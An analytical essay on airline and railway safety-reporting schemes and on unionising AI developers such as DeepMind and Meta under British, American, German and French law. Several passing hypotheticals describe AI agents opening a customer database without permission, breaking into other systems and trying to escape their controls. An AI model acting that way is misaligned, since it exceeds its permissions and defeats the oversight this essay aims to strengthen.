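A recorder can show that an aircraft climbed past its assigned altitude, but not that the pilot misheard an instruction. Airlines rely on their staff to tell them this, and a pilot who expects punishment may keep quiet. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out a scheme to encourage reporting. The airline, the FAA and any union sign a memorandum. The scheme can cover mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers and ramp workers as well as pilots.

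Reports go to an event review committee with one member from management, one from the union and one from the FAA. If the employees have no union, someone else can represent them. The committee investigates each report, decides whether to accept it and agrees on a remedy, such as extra training. Decisions require consensus, which here means that every member finds the result acceptable, even if some would have preferred another. In the altitude case, the union's member might think a conversation is enough while the FAA's inspector wants a full retraining course, and they might settle on one training session.

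The union doesn't have a veto, however. If the committee can't agree on a report that involves an apparent violation of the rules, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it.

Some reports don't qualify for protection:

- reports that appear to involve criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification, which the FAA calls the "Big Five"
- reckless conduct, meaning gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it
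- intentional violations, with a narrow exception for a pilot handling an emergency in flight
- events outside the employee's job
- a repeat of an earlier violation with the same cause, if the committee decides to exclude it

If an employee's report falls under the Big Five, both the airline and the FAA can use all of it against them. When a report is excluded for another reason, the FAA's member passes on basic facts such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation. The FAA can then investigate, but it has to find its own evidence.

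When the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee as long as they complete any training or other remedy. The airline can't use the report for discipline either. It can still punish the employee for the same event if it learned of the event another way, which can lead to disputes over how the airline found out.

The committee can also recommend changes to the airline's practices. Management may adopt, alter or reject these recommendations. If the airline doesn't carry one out, the programme's manager must record why, and the union's member can cite that record later.

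### The breakdown at American Airlines

Any party can leave the programme at any time and for any reason. American Airlines' programme lapsed in October 2008 after 14 years. Other airlines had modelled their own programmes on it, and an editorial in AeroSafety World (2008) credited American with inventing ASAP.

The dispute had gone on for months. ISHN, a workplace safety publication, reported that in April American Airlines and its pilots' union, the Allied Pilots Association, had extended the programme while they discussed protection for pilots who reported problems. NBC DFW reported that the union accused American of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. The union wanted stronger protection in the text, while the airline preferred to keep the existing terms and said the union had refused to extend them. A company spokesman pointed out that pilots could still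 use a separate reporting system run by NASA.

Both sides said they wanted a programme, but they disagreed about whether the old wording protected pilots well enough. Their public statements don't show whether American had punished anyone for an honest report. The union's safety chief blamed a lack of trust, according to *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program*, a USA Today article from that December. Delta had halted its programme two years earlier over disagreements with a different pilots' union.

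In *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008), the Flight Safety Foundation blamed both sides and noted that the programme had lapsed during contract talks. The foundation's president said that nobody should let safety "become a bargaining chip". That is reasonable, but the right to leave the programme was probably the union's best means of getting the protection it wanted. American restored the programme on 27 March 2009, and the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) called it the last big one to return. The airline had gone about five months without reports that might have warned it of an accident.

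### Close calls on the railways

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) lets railway workers report unsafe events and conditions without fear of discipline. The Federal Railroad Administration, the American rail safety regulator, pays for it and began testing it in 2007. As at the airlines, a team from labour, management and the regulator analyses the reports and proposes remedies. The first four participants, Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak, each signed up for a five-year study, according to the agency's *C3RS is Implementing Corrective Actions and Expanding Within the Railroad Industry* (2016).

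Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, studied those four sites over 12 years. They combined interviews, staff surveys at the start and end, the close-call reports and the railways' own accident and discipline records. Their main findings were:

| Outcome | Sites that improved | Size of the change, where reported |
|---|---|---|
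| Derailments | 3 of 4 | 41% fewer derailments from human factors at one site; 30% fewer derailments at another when staff used the system heavily |
| Injuries | 1 of 4 | 18% fewer when staff used the system heavily |
| Discipline hearings | 2 of 4 | |
| Safety culture, according to staff | 4 of 4 | |

These results are encouraging, especially for derailments, which are harder to misreport than attitudes. But the railways volunteered, so they may have been keener on safety than others and might have improved anyway. Periods of heavy and light use may also have differed in other ways. The drop in discipline hearings is hard to interpret, because a system that protects people from discipline could reduce hearings even if nobody worked more safely. The regulator sponsored the evaluation of its own programme and employed one of the authors.

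Only 23 of nearly 800 railways were taking part in the close call system in August 2022, according to the GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit for Congress. In March 2023 all the Class I freight railways, the largest in the country, committed to joining.

One of the railways then tried the system with engineers and conductors at three terminals. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) reports that workers held four of the seven seats on each review team, two from each of the two unions. The other seats went to a manager, a member of the railway's safety department and a federal inspector.

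Even so, their colleagues doubted that the system was confidential or would protect them from discipline, and their reports often had too little detail for the teams to analyse easily. The trial's planned length of 12 months may have added to the distrust, since the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. The railway later extended the trial to about 18 months, but the evaluators had collected their data in the first nine, so attitudes may have improved since. They studied how the railway set up the system and didn't measure whether it prevented accidents.

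The trial had another problem that a large AI company might recognise. One team found that its terminal was using outdated terminology and corrected it there. When the evaluators asked, the team said other locations probably had the same problem, but it hadn't recommended a wider fix.

### What an AI developer could borrow

A flight recorder measures the aircraft, but much of its data also reflects what the pilots did. Such systems monitor workers as well as machines, and unions negotiated the terms of their use partly to control that risk. An AI developer would mainly want to monitor its models, but the logs can also show what staff did, such as who dismissed an alert. Employees at Meta, which already collects their keystrokes, would have good reason to ask who could read such logs.

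The gatekeeper seems fairly easy for AI developers to copy. Suppose an AI agent tries to open a customer's database without permission. The security team needs the technical details immediately, just as an airline's maintenance department needs to know at once about an overheated engine. But the team may not need to know which engineer approved the agent's permissions. The company could hide the name, and a gatekeeper chosen by staff could ask the engineer what happened.

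Hiding names would be harder at an AI developer than at an airline, though. A big airline has so many flights that removing the date and flight number usually protects the crew. If only four engineers share the night shift, their colleagues will guess who it was. The company would also insist on learning names quickly if it suspected someone of stealing model weights or helping an agent escape. The FAA's exception for criminal and deliberate acts is a precedent for this, but staff would want a narrow exception so the company couldn't use it after every alert.

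Protection for honest reports would suit staff who are on call. In June, OpenAI staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. Under a scheme like the airlines', they could have explained why the alert looked harmless without the company using their explanation against them, and the company might have learned how to improve the alert. The scheme would have done less for the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October, because their dispute concerned contact with outsiders. The airline programme does not protect deliberate rule-breaking or disclosures to people outside the programme.

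Three-party review is harder to copy because AI developers have no obvious third party. The FAA can promise not to penalise a pilot, and its inspector can settle some disagreements. No American agency is known to have this role at a frontier developer. An outside evaluator such as METR could be the third party, but it couldn't waive a legal penalty, and companies currently choose their own evaluators. AI engineers don't need a government licence to do their jobs, though, so a binding promise from their employer would remove much of what they have to fear.

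Confidentiality also keeps passengers from reading safety reports about risks they share. The law lets the FAA withhold airline safety reports, and an order from the FAA (2023) requires other agencies that receive them to agree in writing to protect them too. At an AI developer, a similar system might help engineers fix a dangerous fault without anyone telling the people outside the company who had been at risk.

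## What could a union at Google DeepMind, or a works council in the EU, demand?

A recognised union at Google DeepMind in London could make the company negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. It could also ask to discuss military contracts or model testing, but Google could refuse. Recognition would let the union appoint safety representatives, who may inspect the workplace and investigate dangers to staff. Works councils in Germany and France have a stronger position than a British union when an employer wants to use AI on its own workers, but their influence over AI built for customers is much weaker.

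### From a members' vote to a legal claim

The campaign began after Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In May 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to seek recognition (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that there had been no vote among employees generally, although some headlines said that Google's AI workers had voted to unionise. The number of CWU members at DeepMind isn't public, so the 98% result is weak evidence of opinion across the office.

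The CWU and a second union, Unite, then wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK. The campaign demanded that Google stop supplying AI to Israel and the US military, restore its old pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individual staff refuse work on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. DeepMind staff in several countries were also considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

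Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026) adds that the employees wanted more openness about how Google deploys its AI. This was the closest they came to asking for an information right, although the reports don't specify which records they wanted. Nobody is known to have asked for staff to run their own tests. An independent ethics body could run tests, but only if its founding terms gave it a budget and access to models.

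Google rejected the request in a letter dated 19 May and offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026) reported that this opened a 20-working-day window, which the two sides could agree to extend. The talks failed. The CWU's John Chadfield said management had left them to personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. The two unions applied to the CAC on 12 November.

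Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the London staff would vote soon, but no ballot order or date is publicly known. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED saw the application and reported only that the unions had asked the CAC to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. "Soon" is therefore probably the organisers' expectation.

Accounts also differ on how many people the union would represent. WIRED reports about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, whereas Steinhorn gives 1,200, the size of the whole London office. WIRED's figure probably better reflects what the unions requested, since its reporter had the document. The difference could matter for safety because, if "product-focused" excludes the researchers who run evaluations, the union would mostly represent people who see a model late in its development.

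### How the CAC handles a claim

A claim for recognition goes through several stages:

1. The CAC decides whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit must already belong to the unions, which is about 100 people in a unit of 1,000.
2. The employer and the unions try to agree on who belongs in the unit. If they can't, the CAC decides.
3. The CAC checks whether workers support recognition, usually by ordering a secret ballot. If most of the unit are already union members, it can sometimes skip the ballot.
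4. If the unions win, the two sides try to agree on how they will bargain. If they fail, the CAC sets a procedure, and a court can order the employer to follow it.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made this easier from April 2026. Unions no longer have to show at the first stage that a majority of workers would probably support them. In the ballot, they now need only a majority of the votes, whereas before they also needed the support of at least 40% of everyone in the unit. If 500 people in a unit of 1,000 voted and 300 said yes, the unions would now win, but under the old rule they would have needed 400.

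The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) accepts most applications, according to its *CAC Annual Report 2024 25*, but the later stages can be slow. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, are at one of these stages with the CWU's technology branch. They couldn't agree with their employer on who should be in the bargaining unit, so the CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The CWU also applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025. More than a year later, the CAC declared in its *Recognition Decision* (2026) that the union was not entitled to recognition.

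Google might also raise an earlier claim. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists an application by the same two unions against Google UK, but doesn't give the proposed unit or the result. The application probably came out of a campaign described in Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, which sought recognition across Google's British offices after the mass layoffs of 2023. That campaign was about pay, hours, holidays and discipline, not military contracts.

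The earlier claim matters because unions generally can't bring another for substantially the same unit within three years of the CAC accepting the first. Google has about 7,000 employees in Britain, so a unit covering all of them would be very different from one covering 1,000 people at DeepMind. The company would have a better objection to a second claim if the earlier unit was narrower.

An older case, the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2021), looks less relevant. It concerns a complaint against Google UK under "regulation 21A", which most likely refers to Britain's rules on European works councils rather than to union recognition. These councils discuss matters affecting staff in several countries.

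### Prospect's access to Google staff

On 2 November, Prospect announced its access agreement with Google, which lets the union tell staff about the benefits of joining, according to *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026).

The timing suggests that a new law helped. Since 30 October, an independent union has been able to request access to a workplace even if it has no members there. According to Legal 500's *A Trade Union Wants Access To Your Workforce* (2026), the employer has 15 working days to respond, and the two sides then have 25 working days to negotiate. If they don't agree, the union can ask the CAC to order access. Prospect announced its deal on the first working day after the law took effect, so it and Google had probably settled the terms beforehand.

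The right covers employers with at least 21 workers. The government's model terms provide for weekly access, in person or online, and the CAC presumes it should grant a request. An employer that keeps defying the CAC's orders can be fined up to £500,000, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Trade Union Access Is Coming. Is Your Workplace Ready?* (2026).

These visits could help a union find out what worries staff. An evaluator might tell a union official that the company had cut a test short, if the evaluator's confidentiality terms allowed it. But the official would have no right to see the test results, and the union can't use its access to organise a strike.

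From 1 January 2027, employers must also give every worker a statement of the right to join a union. According to A&O Shearman's *New UK Duty To Issue A Statement Of Trade Union Rights* (2026), the statement must name any union the employer recognises, or say that there is none.

### Pay, hours and holidays

DeepMind's management reportedly argues that employees can negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. This roughly matches what the law can force the company to discuss. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, a company compelled to recognise a union must bargain with it over pay, hours and holidays, and the unions asked to bargain over the same three subjects in May. LBC reported that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be out of scope.

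Google can agree to discuss more subjects. The British government's guidance in *Working with trade unions* lets the employer and the union choose which terms their bargaining covers. Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) gives a longer list of subjects for collective agreements, including physical working conditions, discipline and "allocation of work or duties". A right to refuse a project would fit under the last of these. A ban on military contracts would be harder to fit on the list, but Google could still promise one.

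British law requires employers to bargain over fewer subjects than American law, which also includes employees' own safety. But bargaining over pay and hours would still give a union at DeepMind some influence over safety work. It could demand a limit on consecutive night shifts for the people who watch a model's alerts, or extra pay that makes understaffing expensive. It could also ask the company to stop tying evaluators' bonuses to launch dates, a demand about pay that would remove a reason to rush tests.

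Under the 1992 Act, an employer must also give a recognised union the information it needs to bargain effectively, if disclosing it would be good industrial relations practice. This right covers only the subjects for which the union is recognised. A union negotiating over night shifts could probably find out how many alerts staff dealt with after midnight, but it would struggle to get the results of a test for dangerous biological knowledge.

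The employer can also give the information in its own summary, because the Act doesn't require it to hand over original documents. It can withhold information that others gave it in confidence, or whose disclosure would seriously harm the business or national security. At least one of these exceptions would often cover details of military contracts. An American union would have a stronger claim to raw logs.

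#### Enforcing an agreement

If Google agreed to give a staff committee the results of certain tests before each release and then stopped, the union might not be able to sue. A union and an employer can enforce a British collective agreement against each other in court only if it is in writing and expressly says they can. Most agreements are binding "in honour only", as Lewis Silkin puts it, because they lack that provision, and a union at DeepMind would need to insist on including it.

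An individual right to refuse work may be easier to enforce than a committee's right to see results. Terms from a collective agreement can become part of each employee's contract if they suit an individual contract. An engineer whose contract included the right to refuse weapons work could sue over a dismissal that breached that right, even if the union could not enforce the collective agreement.

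Otherwise the union would have to rely mainly on the threat of a strike, and British law protects strikes only over certain kinds of dispute. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), the Court of Appeal stopped a broadcasting union from blocking the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa, then under apartheid. Lord Denning suggested that the union might have had a lawful dispute if it had first asked for a contract term letting members refuse such broadcasts. DeepMind's organisers are asking for a similar term. But senior judges later warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into an employment dispute just by demanding a new clause, so a strike to cancel a military contract would be much riskier than one over the right to refuse to work on it.

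### What safety representatives could inspect

Unite tells Google employees that a recognised union can also consult the company on health and safety. Under the Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977, the union can appoint safety representatives from the workforce, even if its recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays. The employer must give the representatives paid time off for their duties and training, and must set up a safety committee if two of them request one in writing.

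Their powers would be useful at an AI developer, but mostly where the danger is to staff:

| Power | Where it should work | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the workplace, normally every three months | A laboratory where a model controls a robot arm | A model serving customers from a distant data centre |
| Investigate hazards and accidents at the workplace | Distress among evaluators who read violent transcripts | An agent's break-in at another company |
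| See safety documents the law requires the employer to keep, and get other information needed for the role | The risk assessment for overnight shifts | Test results on help with biological weapons |
| Take part in consultation before new technology enters the workplace | A coding agent that engineers must use | The release of the same agent to the public |

The robot arm is the easiest case. If it swung at a technician, a representative could examine the laboratory, talk to the technician in private and ask what the company knew about the fault. The company might also have to explain how the model behaved in earlier tests, because the representative would need this information to investigate the accident properly. The same model could be just as dangerous in a customer's factory, but the representative would have no right to inspect it there.

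A union could argue for a wider reading, because the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public, as well as their staff, from risks created by the way they run their business. A representative could cite this duty and ask the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, to look into a model. But the 1977 regulations describe the representatives' role in terms of the workplace and the employees there, so a court would probably leave it to the regulator to enforce the duty to protect the public.

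Some hazards affect both staff and the public. If staff grew a microbe to check a model's laboratory advice, a leak could infect them first and then people outside. A representative could inspect the containment equipment and ask for the results of earlier safety checks, which would also benefit everyone living nearby. But most of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve a workplace hazard like this one. For example, an agent that attacked a hospital's computers might never put anyone at DeepMind at risk.

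Even where the powers apply, the company could withhold information if disclosing it would substantially damage the business for reasons unrelated to health and safety. Representatives can raise a problem with management and contact an inspector, but they can't order work to stop, as the coal miners' committee effectively can in an emergency. Google could agree to let the safety committee review incidents involving its models as well, which might be a more realistic request than asking a court to interpret the regulations more broadly.

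### German works councils and control over logs

German employees can elect a works council without a recognised union at any workplace with at least five permanent employees, if at least three of them can stand for election. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's consent before it introduces a technical system designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts also apply this rule to systems capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

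Suppose a frontier developer wanted to log everything a coding agent did at its Munich office. Because the logs would also record what engineers did, the works council could insist on conditions, such as hiding the engineers' names unless an elected gatekeeper agreed to reveal them, as American airlines do with flight data. The council might also offer its consent in return for regular reports on the agent's behaviour. The company could refuse the deal, and the conciliation board might decide that the reports were unrelated to staff monitoring.

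The council's power comes from a concern about privacy, so it could sometimes work against safety. If a council limited log retention to a few days, it would protect engineers from unfair scrutiny, but the company could lose evidence of an AI agent's slow attempt to escape its controls. Councils and companies can avoid much of this problem by keeping the full technical record and restricting who may link it to a named person.

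A Hamburg labour court ruling from January 2024 shows one limit of the consent right. A works council wanted to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT at work through their private accounts. The court refused, partly because the employer couldn't see what employees typed and so couldn't monitor them. An AI developer that ran the tool on its own systems would find this argument much harder to make.

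The Act also makes it easier for a council to bring in an AI expert. Councils normally have to show that they need outside help, but since 2021 the law has presumed the need when a council must assess AI to carry out its duties. The employer pays, although it and the council must still agree on the expert and the cost. This is the closest German law comes to a testing right. At an AI developer, an expert could examine the coding agent that staff use, and might find faults that also affect customers. But the council's task would be to assess what the agent means for employees, so it couldn't have the expert test a model that only customers use.

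In larger German companies, the works council also appoints an economic committee. Management must inform the committee about matters such as the production and investment programme, unless this would endanger trade secrets. The committee could probably ask about a planned release and its effects on jobs, but it couldn't stop the release. An AI company would also call many of its evaluation results trade secrets.

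### French committees and new technology

In France, companies with at least 50 employees must consult their social and economic committee, the French equivalent of a works council, before introducing new technology. The committee can appoint an expert to study the plan. The committee pays 20% of the expert's cost and the employer pays the rest. Management can reject the committee's opinion, but it must wait until the committee gives one or the deadline passes. With an expert, the deadline is usually two months.

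A court in Nanterre enforced this duty in February 2025. A company had started piloting several AI tools before its committee had given an opinion. The company argued that it was only experimenting, but the court found that employees were already using the tools, at least in part, and ordered the company to suspend them until the consultation ended.

This ruling could matter to AI developers because they often let their own staff use a new model before customers get it. If that counts as introducing new technology, a French committee could delay the internal trial and have an expert examine the model first. The company would argue that a new version of a familiar assistant isn't new technology. It could also release the model to customers without a trial in France, and the committee would then have no trial to suspend.

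The French Labour Code also requires a committee member who finds a serious risk to public health or the environment to alert the employer. The employer must then examine the situation with that member and explain what it will do. If they disagree, or if the employer does nothing for a month, the member can take the matter to the prefect, the national government's local representative.

This rule seems to fit better than anything in the British regulations when a model gives people real help in making a biological weapon. It would fit poorly if the model mainly helped people steal money online. It also applies only once the committee member has discovered the risk, so it doesn't provide the evaluation results that might reveal one. A prefect's office would probably need outside experts to judge the claim.

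Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own general-purpose models, is the obvious place to try these rights. It has far more than 50 employees, so French law requires it to organise committee elections, although an election can fail if nobody stands. No known public report describes a committee at Mistral hiring an expert to examine a model, delaying an internal trial or raising a public-health alert. Staff could try the consultation right without waiting for a dangerous incident, because it applies whenever the company introduces a new AI tool into their own work.

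## Why are AI developers hard to unionise?

Most researchers and engineers at AI developers in the United States and Britain have a legal right to form a union. The law excludes some staff, but this is a smaller obstacle than slow enforcement, valuable shares, the use of contractors and disagreement over what a union should fight for.

Few American computing workers belong to a union. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) estimates that 239,000 of about 6.5 million people in computer and mathematical occupations were members in 2025, or 3.7%, compared with 10.0% across all occupations. Another 46,000 said that they weren't members but that a union contract covered their jobs. Including them, unions represented 4.4% of people in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 11.2% across all occupations.

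These are survey estimates, and no data were collected for October 2025 because of the government shutdown, so small changes from the year before mean little. The estimates also include public employees, so the rate at private technology companies is probably lower than 3.7%. In professional and technical services, an industry category that includes much software and research work, only 1.3% of employees were members. *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* (Belasco, 2026) describes a public-sector unit of 8,400 IT workers at the University of California, where the union can bargain over how the university deploys AI.

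### Supervisors and managers

The NLRA doesn't protect supervisors, who use independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline or assign other employees, or "responsibly to direct them", among other powers. The head of an evaluation team who decides colleagues' bonuses would almost certainly be a supervisor. A senior researcher who only comments on colleagues' experiments probably wouldn't be. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), a case about hospital nurses, the NLRB held that directing other employees counts only if the employer holds the person accountable for those employees' performance.

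Directing AI agents doesn't make anyone a supervisor, because the definition refers to "other employees" and software isn't an employee. A researcher who once managed three junior colleagues and now manages thirty agents instead might gain the right to unionise.

Managerial employees are a separate category that the Act doesn't mention. The U.S. Supreme Court excluded them from the Act's coverage in *Bell Aerospace* (1974), a case about staff who bought supplies for an aerospace company. It described managerial employees as people who "formulate and effectuate management policies". The NLRB later decided that the buyers didn't fit that description.

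The more worrying case for researchers is *Yeshiva University* (1980). The Court held, by five votes to four, that the university's full-time professors were managerial because together they effectively decided which courses to offer, how to grade and which students to admit. But it also said that engineers who lead teams of professionals can count as ordinary employees despite having "substantial planning responsibility".

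An evaluator who designs tests for a model their managers assign looks much like those engineers. A researcher on a small committee whose advice almost always settles whether a model goes on sale looks more like the professors. So a company that gave a research committee real control over releases might later argue that the members were managers and couldn't unionise.

The exclusions would probably keep out some senior people but leave most research staff eligible. Employers may find them more useful for delaying unionisation. American workers can ask the NLRB for an election once 30% of the proposed unit have shown support, but the company can dispute who belongs in the unit. If the union wins, the company can refuse to bargain, wait for the NLRB to rule against it and then appeal to a federal court.

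For most of 2025, the NLRB also lacked the three members it needs to decide cases, although its regional offices could still hold elections. It can issue decisions again, but disputes can still take years, and the weak penalties that Andrias criticised haven't changed.

### What contracts stop people from saying

An organiser has to tell colleagues what is wrong with the company, and the lifelong ban on criticism in some DeepMind contracts makes that risky. The clause became public on 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori spoke to the BBC about resigning. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, posted the wording from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said he had formally complained about it in September and nothing had changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

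Google has backed down in stages. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that new hires' contracts no longer restricted them after they left, but this didn't change existing contracts. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current employees wanted the clause removed from those too. By 1 December Google was considering amendments that, according to Steinhorn, would apply retroactively. No amended contract is publicly known, so former staff are still relying on a promise that management can withdraw.

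British law already voids the part of the clause that would block protected disclosures, which are reports in the public interest about matters such as crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety. An engineer who reported that a laboratory test had exposed colleagues to a dangerous microbe would have a good chance of protection. One who wrote that Google was releasing models too quickly might not, because that could count as an opinion about company policy.

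The clause's main effect is probably to frighten employees. One told The Washington Post that if Google couldn't enforce it, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The clause doesn't forbid anyone to join a union, and British law protects workers from dismissal for taking part in union activities at an appropriate time. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier developer with such a restrictive clause.

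Ordinary confidentiality terms may be harder to remove, because companies have good reasons to protect model weights and unreleased products. These terms make it harder to organise around safety than around pay. American employees can generally discuss their wages and hours with one another and with a union. But an evaluator who showed a union official the results of a failed test could lose their job, even if those results were the reason they wanted a union.

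### Pay and shares

An engineer at a frontier AI developer could reasonably doubt that a union would raise their salary. Union members earn more than nonunion workers overall, but less in some occupations, including computing. In 2025, the median full-time union member in computing earned $1,665 a week, compared with $2,045 for nonunion workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This doesn't show that unions lower engineers' pay, since members may work for different kinds of employers, including public ones.

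High pay doesn't prevent workers from unionising. Airline captains have unions, and in arts, entertainment and media the median union member earned $2,032 a week, compared with $1,387 for nonunion workers. Pay matters less than whether workers want something their employer won't give them individually.

Shares create a stronger conflict of interest than salaries do. Suppose an engineer holds stock worth $3 million on paper and expects to sell some after the company goes public. A public strike might postpone the offering, and a contract that delayed releases might lower the share price. The engineer could lose more from either than a union would win in wages. After the offering, though, the engineer could afford to strike for months. The planned offering could also help a union, since executives would want to avoid a dispute just before it.

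A company as rich as Google could respond to a union drive by raising pay. Lovely recounts that when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised the salaries and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. The founders were seeking independence, though, rather than a union.

### Loyalty and disagreement

Many engineers have also felt that they didn't need anyone to represent them. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of a Guardian report, describes companies whose flat hierarchies made engineers feel as powerful as their bosses. They had some reason to feel this way, since Google gave way to employees over Project Maven in 2018. JS Tan, who organises tech workers and writes about them, told Smith, in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, that executives later tired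 of employee campaigns and began retaliating. Tan is an advocate, but Google's dismissal of 50 protesters in 2024 fits this account.

Loyalty to a founder may matter more at Anthropic. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic staff were more "Dario-pilled", meaning devoted to Dario Amodei and the company's mission. This is hearsay from a competitor's employee and deserves little weight on its own. The same person said some Anthropic staff were coming round to organising, partly because they worried about corporate governance that would centralise power. Belief in a mission can also lead people towards a union. Belasco writes that the California IT workers identified strongly with their university's public purpose and thought managers were neglecting it.

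People who want a union may disagree about what it should demand first. Liguori told Democracy Now! that the danger lies in "a specific human choice" to use AI without limits, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She thought attention to "rogue" models let executives avoid blame for their current actions. One of her former colleagues believes American staff worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts. Others mainly want to keep their jobs. The Alphabet Workers Union collected 4,500 signatures in 2026 for a call for job security. It has more than 1,400 members at Google and its sister companies but is not recognised as their bargaining agent.

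The disagreement becomes serious when a union has to give something up. If Google offered a right to refuse military work in return for dropping a demand to see evaluation results, Liguori might accept and a researcher worried about loss of control might not. Some demands would suit both, such as a rule protecting people who report failed tests, whether of a targeting system or of an agent that tried to escape its controls. This disagreement therefore seems easier to resolve than the conflict over shares, but somebody has to negotiate the compromise inside the union first.

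Resignations make that work harder. Liguori spent about a year organising and helped arrange a demonstration outside DeepMind's office in February 2026. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working in April, the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract. She left in October, saying that staff should have gone on strike. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* also names Kirsch and the safety researcher Alex Turner, who had resigned in June. People with their skills can easily find other jobs, so an employer may lose its strongest critics before they have persuaded many colleagues.

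### Contractors and separate teams

The industry's structure is probably the biggest obstacle to unionising workers outside the research staff. In 2023 GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by the Japanese company Hitachi, began hiring specialist raters to judge and improve the answers of Google's models. WIRED reported in September 2025 that raters GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other contractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Some raters began organising with the Alphabet Workers Union over pay and job insecurity.

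In August 2025 GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI. One said the company had blamed a "ramp-down" of the project. Two workers filed complaints with the NLRB alleging that GlobalLogic had fired them unfairly, one of them after raising the issue of pay transparency. The dismissals coincided with the organising, but that doesn't establish that the organising caused them. WIRED saw documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train an AI system that could do the rating.

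Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions. American law can treat two companies as joint employers, but the union would have to show that Google directly controlled matters such as the raters' pay, hours or dismissal. Giving the contractor a quality target usually isn't enough. Even if the raters won union recognition at GlobalLogic, they would be bargaining with a company that doesn't decide how Google tests its models, and Google could end the contract.

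A developer's own staff face a smaller version of this problem because they work in separate teams. One OpenAI team noticed early warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Neither group could easily have recognised a shared grievance without knowing what the other had seen. Secrecy makes shared grievances harder to recognise, but staff can still compare working conditions. The California IT workers were also spread across separate departments, but after hundreds of conversations and a survey, they learned that 65% of respondents had taken on, or been asked to take on, extra work because of staff shortages.

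### Staff monitoring at Meta

The campaign at Meta began over the company's collection of employees' keystrokes and mouse movements, which affected them directly. On 12 May 2026, workers in at least five American offices put up flyers for the petition against this tracking. That month, Meta also moved thousands of people into AI teams and dismissed about 10% of its workforce.

A Meta worker in London changed their name on the company's internal platforms to "Union Rep" and started asking colleagues what they wanted to do. They began working with United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the CWU. The worker told Bansal that most colleagues had until recently accepted the risk of a layoff in exchange for high pay, but that "invasive monitoring" and disrespect had changed their minds. In June the organisers reported a good number of sign-ups and were aiming for 500. Meta is not known to have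 recognised the union since.

This is one organiser's account, and it can't be used to separate the effect of staff monitoring from that of the layoffs. It does suggest that pay is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because it no longer deters people from organising when they feel that the rest of the deal has changed. The demands also grew. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, a Meta employee involved in the drive told The Guardian that by July staff wanted a say in everything from the company's products to their own treatment. A grievance about keystroke monitoring might therefore bring in people who would never have joined a campaign about model evaluations but might later support one.

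### How long will researchers be hard to replace?

Lovely argues that AI researchers' leverage is near its peak. Companies can't yet train their best models without them, and the most sought-after can command billion-dollar pay packages. But those researchers are trying to build AI that can do AI research. If they succeed, their employers could buy computer chips instead of hiring people, and researchers would lose their leverage before most other workers did.

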